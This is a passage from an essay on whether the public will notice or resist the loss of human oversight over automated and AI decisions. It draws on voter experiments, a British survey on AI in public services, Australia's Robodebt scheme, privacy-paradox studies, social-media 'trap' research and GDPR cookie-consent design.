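Even voters who recognise a violation may not act on it. Jacob (2024), in *Citizens as a democratic safeguard?*, asked Polish voters to choose between candidates from the country's two main political camps in a hypothetical runoff. Some then learned that their candidate had won and refused to appoint members of another party to the Electoral Commission, while others learned that he had lost and refused to concede. Most disapproved, but the share who said they would vote for him next time barely fell. Better-informed and more liberal voters disapproved more strongly, but even they would not necessarily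 have removed him.

Long experience of democracy does not seem to make people more vigilant. Other research by Frederiksen, summarised in The Loop's *When democratic experience distorts democracy*, found that citizens of young democracies punish governments for violations while citizens of old ones do not. People in long-established democracies may therefore be poor at defending a new kind of oversight, even though they are used to checks on power.

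### Six violations by one governor

Other evidence is more encouraging. Yeung (2025), in *Dynamic Democratic Backsliding*, asked 4,234 Americans to imagine a state governor who shared their party and their policy views. The imagined governor committed six violations, three months apart. They included ruling by executive order when legislators would not pass his bills, and proposing to abolish the bipartisan election commission. After each violation, respondents said whether they would vote in a recall election to remove him before his term ended.

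Only 18 to 19 per cent of respondents supported the governor through all six violations. In a comparison group, the governor did six controversial but democratic things, such as vetoing a bill, and 40 per cent never voted to remove him. The other 60 per cent voted at least once to remove a governor from their own side who had broken no democratic rule, so recalling a governor was probably an easier decision in the survey than in real life.

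The order of the violations affected how quickly people turned against the leader. When he began with the most serious, 52 per cent wanted to remove him immediately, compared with 30 per cent when he began with the mildest. By the sixth violation, almost the same share of each group still did not want to remove him. Yeung suggests that some people may keep a running total of a leader's offences and act once it passes a threshold.

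His American respondents were far more willing to punish a leader than Jacob's Polish respondents, perhaps partly because the Americans could remove their governor without choosing a replacement, whereas the Poles would have had to help the other side win. But both groups knew exactly who was responsible and could vote against him.

### Whom to punish for lost oversight of AI

The parents whose disabled son lost half his care hours would struggle to identify who was responsible. The local authority bought the system, a supplier built it on another company's AI model, a ministry set the savings target, and parliament never required a right of appeal to a human. The council leader may have inherited the contract, and the opposition may use the same software in a neighbouring authority that it runs. Each parent also has only one vote, and must weigh schools, taxes and housing as well as care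 when casting it.

Suppose a thousand agencies and firms each remove one way of challenging a decision, under governments of every party. Each removal affects few people, and nobody is responsible for more than a small part of the whole. Yeung's respondents could count six violations against one governor. If six different bodies had committed them under three successive governments, respondents could not have held all six against one leader. The public also cannot vote out the heads of AI companies, although they are better known than any procurement officer.

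Some responsibility remains. Ministers answer for their departments, and legislatures can require human appeals across the public sector, so voters could reasonably blame them for failing to do so. Robodebt, Australia's automated scheme for reclaiming welfare payments, can help show how far blame reaches ministers. With private firms, a customer whose bank offers no human review can switch to another bank, if that one still offers it.

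The lack of a culprit could also help people who want to restore oversight. Leaders who expand their own power benefit from party loyalty. In the study by Wunsch and colleagues, sharing a candidate's party affected respondents' choices more than any other factor, and other experiments find that people tolerate more from their own side. Voters have no comparable loyalty to many separate software contracts. A politician who campaigned for appeals decided by humans would not have to ask anyone to abandon their party or admit that their leader threatened democracy.

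Poland shows how such a campaign might work. Voters removed the Law and Justice government in October 2023, and observers gave much of the credit to young, liberal-minded women angered by a further restriction on abortion. The opposition leader, Donald Tusk, presented the election as a contest over liberal democracy, connecting this concrete grievance to the broader loss of checks on the government. A party might similarly connect cuts to a child's care to the loss of human oversight of AI.

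Until a party does, however, oversight probably suffers more from having no culprit for people to blame than it gains from having no leader for them to support. A leader trying to expand his power has to keep winning elections, so he needs people's loyalty or at least their votes. An agency can replace its appeals staff with software without either, as long as nobody stops it, and people who are neither loyal nor angry are unlikely to intervene.

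### Governments that claim credit for AI

A government might also present AI-led growth as its own achievement, which would give voters someone to credit or blame. It would then have a political reason to resist any oversight that might slow growth, even if it did not want to amass power.

Research on economic voting suggests that governments can benefit from growth they did not cause. The economist Justin Wolfers found that voters in oil-producing American states tended to re-elect their governors when the oil price rose and to remove them when it fell, although governors have little control over it. Similarly, the political scientists Daniela Campello and Cesar Zucco found that the political success of Latin American presidents depended heavily on commodity prices and American interest rates. A government could plausibly gain in the same way from AI that foreign companies developed.

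Voters may be more discerning if they compare their economy with those of other countries. Mark Kayser and Michael Peress found evidence that they do, though later researchers have disputed it. If AI made every country richer at about the same rate, such voters would give their own government little credit. They would reward it for faster growth than in neighbouring countries, which would make it reluctant to adopt safeguards that those countries lacked.

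Claiming credit for AI-led growth is also risky for the government, because voters may then blame it for job losses or a slump, as happened to the oil-state governors when oil prices fell. If ministers have openly fought a law on appeals heard by humans, people who lose their care hours also know whom to vote against.

The penalty for blocking oversight might still be small. In Frederiksen's experiments, candidates gained about twice as much support from being very competent rather than average as they lost by behaving undemocratically. The setting was different, but a government known for delivering AI growth could gain and lose support in similar proportions if voters saw blocking oversight as comparable to ignoring the courts. If voters saw it as a technical dispute about software, the government would keep the whole gain. Ministers could make the second view more likely by avoiding an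 open fight, claiming credit for national growth while leaving each agency to decide whether to keep appeals to a human.

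## Automated public services: a British experiment and Australia's Robodebt

Most people will first encounter government AI in a public service. A tax office can use a single contract to speed up refunds and stop employing the people who hear appeals. Reading about the promised benefits of AI services like this raised British respondents' trust in government, but a further paragraph about the risks lowered it by about twice as much.

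Robodebt, Australia's automated welfare-debt scheme, is a real case, but its software did simple arithmetic rather than what people now call AI. The scheme also took money from people instead of giving them anything. It therefore shows how a public responds to harm from an automated system, but not how it would respond to abundance.

### Faster services, with and without a warning

In a May 2025 working paper, *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr analysed the answers of 1,198 people in the UK. A peer-reviewed version does not seem to have followed. The respondents came from an online panel and matched the population on age, sex and political affiliation. Each read three descriptions of how their country's government might handle tax returns, welfare applications and bail decisions.

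There were five versions of each description. In one, humans did the work, slowly and with some mistakes. In another, an AI system did it and brought clear benefits. Tax refunds arrived much faster, for example, and welfare decisions took days instead of weeks. The other three versions repeated these benefits and added a warning:

- Dependency: the state has lost so much human expertise that it can hardly check the AI or do without it.
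- Lack of contestability: officials approve the AI's decisions without really reviewing them, and people struggle to get a human to hear an appeal.
- Opacity: nobody knows how the AI reaches its decisions, because the supplier keeps this secret.

These warnings cover most of what human oversight means here, because opacity stops people from understanding a system, lack of contestability stops them from challenging and correcting it, and dependency stops them from switching it off. After each description, respondents rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the government and how much they felt they had lost control over its decisions.

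| Version | Trust in government | Sense of lost control |
|---|---|---|
| Human officials | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI with benefits | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| Benefits and dependency | 2.70 | 5.43 |
| Benefits and lack of contestability | 2.76 | 5.36 |
| Benefits and opacity | 2.66 | 5.43 |

The benefits made people trust the government more but feel less in control of it. Respondents also said whether the state should use more AI, less or about the same. After the human version, 45.4 per cent wanted more, compared with 23 per cent after the version with benefits, perhaps because that version already gave them the AI they wanted. Once a warning was added, between 65.6 and 70.5 per cent wanted less.

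The share of people who felt a lack of control rose from 45.4 per cent in the human version to 81.6 per cent in the dependency version. The paper also gives 45.4 per cent as the share who wanted more AI, which may be a coincidence or a copying mistake. The averages in the table show the same large rise in feeling a lack of control.

### Failure by success

Wuttke and colleagues fear a process they call "failure by success". AI makes a service faster and cheaper, people like it, and the government uses AI more widely. As it does so, officials lose the ability to check the systems and citizens lose ways to challenge them. Eventually people notice and lose trust in the government as well as in the AI.

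If this is right, most people who accept the new service for its benefits don't realize how much oversight they have lost, and would object if they knew. A government therefore couldn't count on their lasting consent, but it could still remove much of the oversight before they noticed.

There is some evidence that people are more aware than this suggests. Before the main experiment, Wuttke and colleagues tested the descriptions on 301 other people and asked them extra questions. Reading only about the benefits made people agree more strongly that the government could no longer function without AI. The increase was 0.81 points, about half the 1.57 points produced by the explicit warning about dependency. If people in the main experiment drew the same conclusion, they saw part of the downside and still trusted the government more, which looks closer to consent. But reading only about the benefits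 had no clear effect on whether people thought they could challenge an unfair decision, so they may have overlooked the loss of appeals.

The warnings also describe much more than lost oversight. In the tax version of the dependency warning, the AI makes systematic errors with self-employed people's returns, and the remaining staff can't find the cause. The opacity warning mentions suspicions that the AI favours the wealthy. The warning about tax appeals says an "anonymous machine" makes the most important decisions, and respondents then have to say whether "anonymous forces" control decisions that affect their lives. No version describes an AI that makes good decisions nobody can challenge. Some respondents may have been objecting to the errors or the unfairness, or echoing the wording.

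The experiment also took place in a single sitting, whereas failure by success is supposed to happen over years. Respondents had to spend at least 30 seconds on a description, so they had time to take in the warning. In real life, somebody has to discover the problem and get people to pay attention to it, which is hardest when the system is opaque and the experts have left. People who have enjoyed fast refunds for a decade might react more angrily to such news than the respondents did, or they might not mind. Aljuneidi, Heuten and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Automation and Discretion*, came a little closer to real use by having 43 people try a simulated self-service kiosk, but that is still far from living with an automated service.

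### Would a bigger benefit have been enough?

Wuttke and colleagues did not vary the size of the benefit within each service, but respondents valued the benefits more in some services than in others, so the separate results for each service allow a rough comparison. The first column below shows how much trust rose when AI with benefits replaced human officials. The other columns show how much trust then fell when a warning was added, calculated by subtraction.

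| Service | Gain from benefits | Fall with dependency | Fall with lack of contestability | Fall with opacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | 0.41 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.06 |
| Welfare | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 1.07 |
| Bail | 0.38 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

The benefits raised trust most in welfare, where applicants to the human-run service waited four to six weeks and some suffered hardship as a result. But the warnings lowered trust about as much there as elsewhere. Frederiksen found a similar pattern with political candidates: competence won them support but didn't make voters mind their violations less.

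In welfare, the benefits nearly made up for two of the three warnings. Trust was 0.20 points lower than with human officials when people could not easily appeal, and 0.24 points lower when the state depended on AI. Both differences could be due to chance, so the paper's claim that its effects are robust across all three services is too strong. If the effects of benefits and warnings add together, as they seem to here, a benefit about twice as large as the average one would have cancelled out the loss of trust.

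That is a rough guess from three services whose descriptions differed in many other ways. Trust in government is also only one part of public tolerance. Even in welfare, people who read a warning felt much less in control than those who read about human officials, and were more likely to want less AI. A large enough benefit might therefore preserve people's trust in a government even if they still disliked how it made decisions.

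### Trading mistakes for speed

Another set of experiments did vary the size of the benefit. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, asked people whether they would rather have a public servant or an AI program handle a welfare application. In a survey of 987 Americans, the AI would cut an eight-week wait by one to six weeks but raise the rate of wrongful refusals by 5 to 30 percentage points. Respondents would accept an extra 2.4 percentage points of wrongful refusals for each week saved.

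In a British survey about Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit, the 1,462 respondents were willing to accept a 5-percentage-point rise in wrongful refusals to get decisions a week earlier. Among 1,000 eligible applicants, that would mean 50 more wrongful refusals.

Some of the British respondents also read that applicants could appeal to a public servant if the AI refused them. They believed this, but it made no significant difference to their willingness to let AI decide, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out a large effect. This is surprising given how sharply trust fell in the other experiment when people couldn't get a proper appeal. A plausible explanation is that people think little about appeals in the abstract, but get angry when they hear of someone who was treated unfairly and couldn't get a hearing. If so, few people would defend the right to a human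 appeal until they heard of someone it had failed.

In both countries, welfare claimants were less willing than other people to let AI decide, by almost 6 points on a 100-point scale, even though claimants would get their money sooner. Non-claimants overestimated how willing claimants would be, even in Britain, where Dong and colleagues paid them for accurate guesses. In a third survey, of 800 Americans, claimants gave speed about half as much weight as other people did.

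A majority might therefore accept a faster system on behalf of a minority who would rather not have it. Many of the losses from automated government could fall on small groups, such as families with a disabled child, while most people notice only that services are quicker and cheaper.

### Is human control valued for its own sake?

Several other studies suggest that people care more about what a system delivers than about who is in charge of it. The University of Exeter's *Human input boosts citizens’ acceptance of AI and perceptions of fairness* describes an experiment on AI in public services. More human involvement made people more willing to accept AI, but accuracy and cost mattered more to them.

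The findings are not all consistent. Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2025), in *Determinants of Citizen Acceptability of Predictive Tools in Children's Social Care*, notes that one medical experiment found human involvement and explanations mattered most. But the experiment described accuracy only in vague terms such as "somewhat better", which may have led people to give accuracy less weight.

His own planned experiment comes close to testing the abundance argument. It asks British adults to choose between tools that help social workers decide which children to investigate. The tools differ in how many more at-risk children they identify, how easy they are to understand, and how easily social workers can override them. The answers should show how many more at-risk children a tool would have to identify for people to accept it even if nobody could understand it. He registered the plan in June 2025, and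 no results appear to be available yet.

A laboratory experiment gives a further reason to doubt that people value control for its own sake. Engel (2026), in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, describes how he and his colleagues had participants earn money through a tedious task and pay 30 per cent of it in tax. The tax went to one or more of ten organisations. Participants could pay some of their earnings for a say in which ones received it, rather than leave it to chance. The more influence they could get, the more they paid for it.

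Engel and his colleagues concluded that people had paid mainly to get the money where they wanted it to go, rather than out of a taste for control. Most participants also expected other people to choose organisations that they themselves found acceptable. If citizens think of human oversight in the same way, they may give it up when AI systems seem to give them what they want without it.

### How Robodebt worked

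Australian welfare recipients reported their income every fortnight, and their payments depended on it. Robodebt compared these reports with annual income figures from the tax office, which it spread evenly over 26 fortnights, a method called income averaging. Suppose a woman earned A$13,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. Averaging would give her an income of A$500 a fortnight for the whole year. She would appear to have earned money while on benefits, even though she had truthfully reported earning nothing, and the government could demand some of her benefits back.

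Field points out in *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* that algorithms for finding overpayments were not new. Under Robodebt, though, an averaged income figure could now become a debt without an official first establishing what the person had actually earned. People who disagreed had to prove the figure wrong, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

The scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. Not everyone had paid by the time it ended, and The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a statement by the Labor government that came to power in 2022, puts the number of victims at over 500,000, which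 is still only about one Australian in fifty.

### Three years of complaints

Robodebt continued even though people had noticed the harm. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, found that the scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. The government kept it going for almost three more years, and voters re-elected the government in May 2019 while the scheme was still running.

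The government announced in November 2019 that it would stop raising debts from averaged income alone, and late that year the Federal Court found the scheme unlawful. In 2020 the government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement with victims and decided to cancel the debts based on averaging. Courts therefore did more than voters to end the scheme. Labor later promised a royal commission and won the 2022 election, so the issue had some political weight, but by then the scheme had been over for more than two years.

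The delay may be partly due to who the victims were. In her report, excerpted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes called anti-welfare rhetoric "easy populism" and noted that politicians of more than one party had used it. She found that welfare fraud was tiny, although ministers had implied otherwise for years. Someone who believes that many claimants are cheats may see a debt notice as evidence that the system is working.

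### Whom the Royal Commission blamed

The Royal Commission heard from 115 witnesses over 46 days of hearings. In its report, the commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", quoted in JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023).

Holmes criticised ministers and officials. The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’* reports that she accused two ministers, Christian Porter and Stuart Robert, of making misleading statements to the media, and a third, Michael Keenan, of failing to ensure the scheme was legal. She also condemned another minister's media campaign to hit back at critics. At least three people appeared to have killed themselves because of debt notices, and she was confident there had been other such tragedies.

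In a sealed chapter, she also referred people for possible civil or criminal action. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* explains that six of them were referred to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC): five officials and the former prime minister Scott Morrison, who was social services minister when the scheme began.

NACC (2026) found that two of the officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and that Morrison and the other three had not. One of the two had intentionally misled another department while it was preparing a Cabinet submission in 2015. The Commonwealth Ombudsman could still investigate complaints about government schemes like Robodebt, but the second official intentionally misled it in 2017. Oversight of AI faces the same danger, because an outside investigator usually has to rely on what the agency and its supplier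 say about how a system works.

Morrison welcomed the findings. In a statement reported by AAP, he said that he had relied on his department's advice and that the advice was wrong. Ministers faced public criticism, but the only findings of corruption were against officials.

### Would anyone have objected without the debts?

If Robodebt had calculated every debt correctly, officials would still have stopped checking people's earnings before sending out debts, and recipients would still have had to prove a computer wrong, but hardly anyone would have had a reason to try. There would probably have been no class action, because there would have been no unlawful debts to sue over, and no royal commission. Some lawyers and welfare groups might have objected to the process, but critics took years to stop the actual scheme even with hundreds of thousands of victims on their side.

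Automation that gives people money may attract even less scrutiny, because a person who needs money and gets it within days has little reason to ask whether a human checked the decision. In its annual report for 2019–20, which Dong and colleagues quote, the Australian government said it had processed 1.3 million unemployment claims in 55 days, work that would normally have taken two and a half years. It also said it had automated the processing of most claims.

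Similarly, people in the British experiment who read only about the benefits of AI felt somewhat less in control but trusted the government more. This sense of lost control might still matter if it built up over many services and years. The experiment cannot show whether it would, and nothing in it suggests that the feeling alone would drive people to resist.

The aftermath of Robodebt also suggests that harm gets a stronger response than lost oversight does. Victims got a settlement and had their debts cancelled within about a year of the scheme's end. Stronger rules for future systems have been harder to win. NACC says the government has carried out the Royal Commission's recommendations for improving the relevant processes, and considers this enough to prevent the same corrupt conduct. But in March 2026, more than ten years after Robodebt began, the independent MP Kate Chaney (2026) was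 still calling for a law on automated decisions across the public service, with mandatory transparency, safeguards and oversight.

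## Free online services and the surrender of personal data

Free online services are the closest precedent for cheap AI services, and a better guide than Robodebt to how the public behaves when a technology keeps benefiting it. Search engines, email, maps and social media gave users large benefits at no charge, and over about twenty years the companies behind them learned where their users went, what they bought and whom they talked to. No aggrandizer drove this, and nobody had to support a company politically to use its search engine.

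Most people tell pollsters that they object to online tracking, yet they keep using free services that collect their data. Researchers call this mismatch the privacy paradox. Marketers usually explain the continued use as a trade, in which people know they are handing over data and think the services are worth it. Given people's objections, it is unclear whether they ever consented.

### Friends' email addresses for a pizza

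In 2014 every undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology could claim $100 in bitcoin, and about 3,100 signed up. The economists Susan Athey, Christian Catalini and Catherine Tucker used the giveaway for an experiment (*The Digital Privacy Paradox*, 2017). They asked students for their friends' email addresses and offered some students a free pizza for answering. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017), students had to give three addresses to get the pizza, and an overwhelming majority chose to do so.

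Most of the students who were offered no pizza also gave their friends' real addresses. The pizza reduced the already small group who protected their friends by entering invalid ones. It had about the same effect on students who had said they cared about privacy as on the rest.

The experiment doesn't show why the students gave up their friends' email addresses for pizza. Some may have reasonably judged that an email address is hardly secret on a campus and that lunch was worth more. Others may have assumed that every company already had the addresses, or may not have wondered what would happen to them. All of these students would have entered the same information, so the results are equally consistent with consent, resignation and unawareness. The addresses also belonged to other people, who had no say and benefited only if the student shared the pizza.

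Athey told Stanford that firms with better privacy policies generally don't gain customers as a result. She has consulted for Microsoft, but her observation fits another part of the experiment, in which students had to choose a digital wallet for their bitcoin. The wallets differed in how much they exposed to companies, the government or the public. Many students chose the first wallet listed, regardless of what they had said about privacy. If list order can determine which wallet people choose, their choice is weak evidence of how much they value control.

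### Resignation or a bargain?

*The Tradeoff Fallacy*, by Turow, Hennessy and Draper, reports a telephone survey of 1,506 American adults who used the internet, conducted in early 2015 with a response rate of about 10 per cent. Ninety-one per cent disagreed that a discount made it fair for companies to collect information about them without their knowledge, and 71 per cent disagreed that free wireless internet entitled a shop to monitor what they did online while they were there. Only 4 per cent accepted all three of the tradeoffs presented in the survey. By a looser measure, which averaged each person's answers, 21 per cent believed in such tradeoffs.

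The survey measured resignation with two other statements. One was "I want to have control over what marketers can learn about me online", and the other was that the respondent had come to accept having little control. Fifty-eight per cent agreed with both. Turow and colleagues call these people resigned and argue that resignation is why many Americans appear to be trading their data for benefits.

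They then asked respondents whether they would let their usual supermarket record everything they bought in return for discounts. Forty-three per cent said they would, twice the share who believed in tradeoffs. Of those who accepted, 57 per cent were resigned and 32 per cent believed in tradeoffs. Resigned people were no more common in this group than in the whole sample, where they made up 58 per cent, so their majority does not by itself show that resignation explains acceptance. The published percentages allow a rough estimate of how many people in each group accepted.

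| Group | Share of sample | Share of those who accepted | Estimated acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resigned | 58% | 57% | 42% |
| Not resigned | 42% | 43% | 44% |
| Believe in tradeoffs | 21% | 32% | 66% |
| Do not believe in tradeoffs | 79% | 68% | 37% |

People who believed such bargains are fair were much more likely to accept them, but Turow and colleagues report almost exactly zero correlation between resignation and acceptance. Their claim that people who give up data are more likely to be resigned than to be weighing costs and benefits is true only because resigned people are more common overall.

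The survey also weakens the marketers' case. About two-thirds of those who took the discount did not believe such tradeoffs were fair in general, yet a supermarket would count them as satisfied customers. Resignation might matter more with services that are harder to refuse than a loyalty card, but the survey did not test those.

Many people were also unaware of how their data could be used. Acceptance of the supermarket's deal fell from 43 per cent to 33 per cent when interviewers said the shop might infer from purchases whether the customer bought low-fat food, to 21 per cent when it might infer details about the family's health, and to 19 per cent when it might infer the customer's race or ethnicity. More than half of those who accepted the original deal would therefore have rejected it on that last condition. Asking eight such questions in a row may have made people warier, but the fall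 is large. Sixty-five per cent also did not know that a website with a privacy policy could still share their information without permission.

More information might not lead to more resistance. The people who knew the most about marketing practices were more likely to be resigned, and among both the resigned and everyone else, those who knew more were more willing to hand over shopping data. These are only correlations, and better-educated people were also more resigned. Still, the findings give some reason to doubt that explaining AI systems to the public would be enough to protect human oversight.

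### What students would pay for everyone to leave

People can also dislike a service, understand it and keep using it because everyone else does. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) tested this with American college students who used TikTok or Instagram. Students stated how much they would have to be paid to deactivate their account for four weeks. To encourage honest answers, the researchers said that a computer would generate an offer for one randomly selected student at each university, who would take part only if the offer exceeded the amount they had asked for.

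The students answered for different situations, in this order:

1. They deactivate their own account and everyone else stays.
2. They deactivate their own account after the researchers have offered the other participating students at their university money to do the same.
3. They decide for all the participating students, themselves included. Either everyone's account goes or everyone's stays.

In the last situation, students could ask for money, as before, or give up money to have the platform switched off for the whole group.

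| Average among users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed if others are asked to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share willing to pay for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |

Students who didn't use TikTok would have paid even more, $65 on average, to get the others off it. Opinion on Instagram was more divided, and the median user would have had to be paid $10 to agree to a general shutdown.

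It seems odd that the same people would want $55 to leave TikTok and also pay $24 to be rid of it. The puzzle disappears once being left out counts as a cost. Set the value of a campus without TikTok at zero. The average user is at −$24, because she would pay that much to get there. Leaving alone would make her $55 worse off than she is now, which puts her at −$79:

value of using − value of being left out = −24 − (−79) = 55

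She stays because −$24 is better than −$79. The $55 difference measures how much worse off she would be as the one person without TikTok, but an economist who saw only that figure would conclude that TikTok was benefiting her considerably. The −$79 is calculated from averages, but it is fairly close to the −$65 for real non-users. Users who would prefer the platform not to exist most often gave fear of missing out as their reason for still being on it.

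This is why heavy use doesn't prove approval. It shows that people prefer having a product to being without it when others have it, but not whether they like that situation. Donaldson (2026), in *How do social media platforms trap users in networks they would rather leave*, likewise argues that a platform need not addict anyone if leaving is worse than staying. A company can even gain customers by making life worse for people who don't buy its product. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of iPhones, which single out people without one by showing messages from Android phones in green bubbles.

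As a check, the researchers asked the same questions about navigation apps such as Google Maps, which don't make non-users feel excluded. The average student who used these apps wanted to be paid before agreeing to a general shutdown. The negative values for social media are therefore unlikely to come from how the questions were asked or from a general dislike of technology companies.

The trap is hard to escape even if users agree to quit together. TikTok users still wanted to be paid $39 to leave when the researchers had asked the others to leave too. Each member of a voluntary pact would therefore have a reason to rejoin, so the pact would need enforcement. People who leave together may also move to another platform. Bursztyn and Gentzkow found that people valued other social apps more under a collective TikTok ban than when they alone had to give up TikTok.

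There are reasons to treat the dollar amounts with caution. Only 57 per cent of the TikTok users and 46 per cent of the Instagram users who began the survey agreed to take part in a deactivation study, and those who refused probably liked the platforms more. The mass deactivation never took place, because it required two-thirds of a university's students to sign up and no university came near that share. Bursztyn and colleagues concede that their wording may have come close to deception, although students asked about Instagram put the chance of a mass deactivation at about 45 per cent. The answers also depended on the question. While 60 per cent of TikTok users would pay for a month without it on campus, only 33 per cent said they would prefer to live in a world without it. Among Instagram users, more preferred a world without the platform (57 per cent) than would pay for a month without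 it.

The evidence that users value leaving a platform alone differently from leaving it together is much stronger than the evidence on how many want the platforms gone. The finding also concerns social media as a whole, rather than data collection in particular. Students may have wanted a month off TikTok because it took up their evenings, without thinking about their data.

### When AI would work the same way

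TikTok is hard to leave because people who quit lose touch with friends. Quitting a chatbot does not have this effect, but people who refuse AI could fall behind rivals who use it, which can also make AI hard to give up.

*Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025) measured what parents would pay for three months of an unrestricted AI tool for their teenager's education. In experiments with about 2,000 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain, demand rose steeply with the share of other teenagers parents believed were using AI. The paper concludes that competitive pressure can spread a technology "even if most adopters would prefer a collective ban".

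University students expect to feel the same pressure. *Towards an AI Buddy for every University Student* (2026) reports a survey about an imaginary AI study companion. Only 27 per cent thought its users would have an advantage over other students, and 45 per cent weren't sure. But 58 per cent said they would feel compelled to adopt it if others were gaining an advantage. The question was hypothetical, and students were generally inclined to use the companion anyway.

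For an AI service to become a trap, other people's use must hurt those who refuse it, and users must be worse off than if nobody had it. Tutoring for a competitive exam could meet both conditions, since the number of university places stays the same however well everyone is taught. Medical advice probably wouldn't, because nobody else's health suffers when a neighbour's AI system catches her cancer early. Medical AI resembles Maps more than TikTok in this respect, and heavy use of it would be much better evidence that people want it than heavy use of a trap would be.

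The choice about human oversight is often between a supervised system and a cheaper unsupervised one. Suppose two law firms in a town use AI to draft wills, and a solicitor at each firm reads every will before the client signs it. One firm drops the check, cuts its prices by a third and takes most of the business, so the other follows. Both firms and their clients may have preferred to keep the check, and the clients now get cheaper wills with more mistakes. But if the clients would rather have the saving than the check, competition has given them what they want. Sales figures would be the same whichever the clients preferred.

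Rising use of AI among people who say they distrust it is therefore weak evidence that they have come to accept it. It is also weak evidence that they are trapped into using it because others do, unless someone asks what they would want if everyone else had to stop too. The same experiment could put a price on oversight by asking firms how much they would need to be paid to keep human oversight when their competitors don't, and how much they would pay for a law requiring all their competitors to keep it too.

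Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Product market traps in social media* that the case for regulating social media is strongest for design features that penalize people for staying away. An equivalent rule for AI might stop a bank or benefits office from giving slower service to anyone who asks for a human.

### Making refusal easy, and keeping it laborious

The European Union tried to restore people's control over their personal data with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It lets people see, correct and in many cases delete what companies hold about them. If a company relies on people's consent to use their data, they must be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it. Most Europeans encountered the new rules as pop-ups asking them to accept cookies, the small files that let companies track visitors between websites.

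Many companies designed consent pop-ups that made refusing harder than agreeing. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) examined pop-ups on popular British websites and found that only about one in eight met minimal legal requirements. In the paper's experiment, which had only 40 participants, taking the reject button off the first screen, so that refusing took an extra step, raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. The French data regulator fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million because users could accept cookies in one click but needed several to refuse.

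In April 2021, Apple began requiring any iPhone app that wanted to track people across other companies' apps and websites to show a prompt with one button to allow it and another to refuse. Previously, iPhone owners who wanted to limit tracking for advertising had to find the option in the settings. The analytics firm Flurry estimated that only around 4 per cent of American users allowed tracking in the first weeks. AppsFlyer, which measures app advertising, counted different apps and users and put the figure nearer 40 per cent. By either estimate, most people refused tracking when they could do so with a single tap.

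Some of those who refused had probably been resigned to tracking until the prompt gave them an easy way to stop it, and others may not have known they were being tracked. But people gave up nothing by refusing, because Apple barred apps from withholding features from those who did. Someone who had been happy to trade her data for free apps would still refuse if she could keep the apps anyway. The refusals show that most people disliked tracking, but not that they would have given up a free service to stop it.

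Inertia can also lead people to share less data. *(Un)informed Consent* (Utz, Degeling and colleagues, 2019) tested different pop-ups on more than 80,000 visitors to a German website. When visitors had to choose which kinds of tracking to permit, and every box started unticked, fewer than 0.1 per cent allowed them all. Many people do whatever takes least effort, so the design of the screen largely determines the result. That makes the low figure poor evidence of near-unanimous opposition to tracking, just as a high acceptance rate is poor evidence of approval when the reject button is hard to find.

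Neither measure gave people back full control. Meta, Facebook's owner, expected Apple's change to cost it about $10 billion in revenue in 2022, so the prompt had some effect. But *Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues, 2022) compared 1,759 iPhone apps before and after the change and found that many still contained tracking software, with some using other methods to recognise the same phone. Refusing tracking also doesn't affect the data that companies collected years ago.

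Apple could change so much at once because it controlled the operating system, but it was not a neutral party, since it also sells advertising. Probably no one has similar control over the AI systems in tax offices and hospitals. A government could write a standard prompt into its contracts, but it would often be restricting its own agencies.

### Control of data and control of decisions

Losing control of data differs from losing control of decisions. Most people never feel any particular harm from tracking, so they can easily ignore it for decades. When an AI system halves a disabled child's care hours, his parents know that month, and they have more reason to object than a shopper whose supermarket has guessed her holiday dates. People may therefore be less patient with AI than their long patience with tracking suggests.

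Losing control of decisions is also more worrying than losing personal data in other ways. People who had given up their data could still vote, sue and complain to a regulator, and human legislators wrote the GDPR in response to such complaints. If unsupervised AI systems also handle complaints, people lose some of the means they might use to regain oversight. Refusing is also less useful. An iPhone owner who blocks tracking protects herself whatever her neighbours do, but a taxpayer cannot choose another tax office, and if she persuades hers to have a human review her return, the AI system still processes everyone else's.

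European law connects the two. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. Under some of the exceptions, they can still insist on human intervention. A council could make that right as easy to use as Apple's prompt by printing a box on the letter for parents to tick. But the box would help only if the council still employed someone who could work out how many hours of care the boy needs.

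## Payments to everyone: Alaska's oil dividend and a public fund of AI shares

Hungarian villagers could lose their public-works jobs for voting the wrong way. Officials have no such hold over people when a payment goes to every resident, because the government's opponents get the same cheque as its supporters. Politicians and AI companies in the United States now propose paying everyone a share of the wealth from AI. If such payments led people to accept losing human oversight, the reason would have to be something other than fear of punishment.

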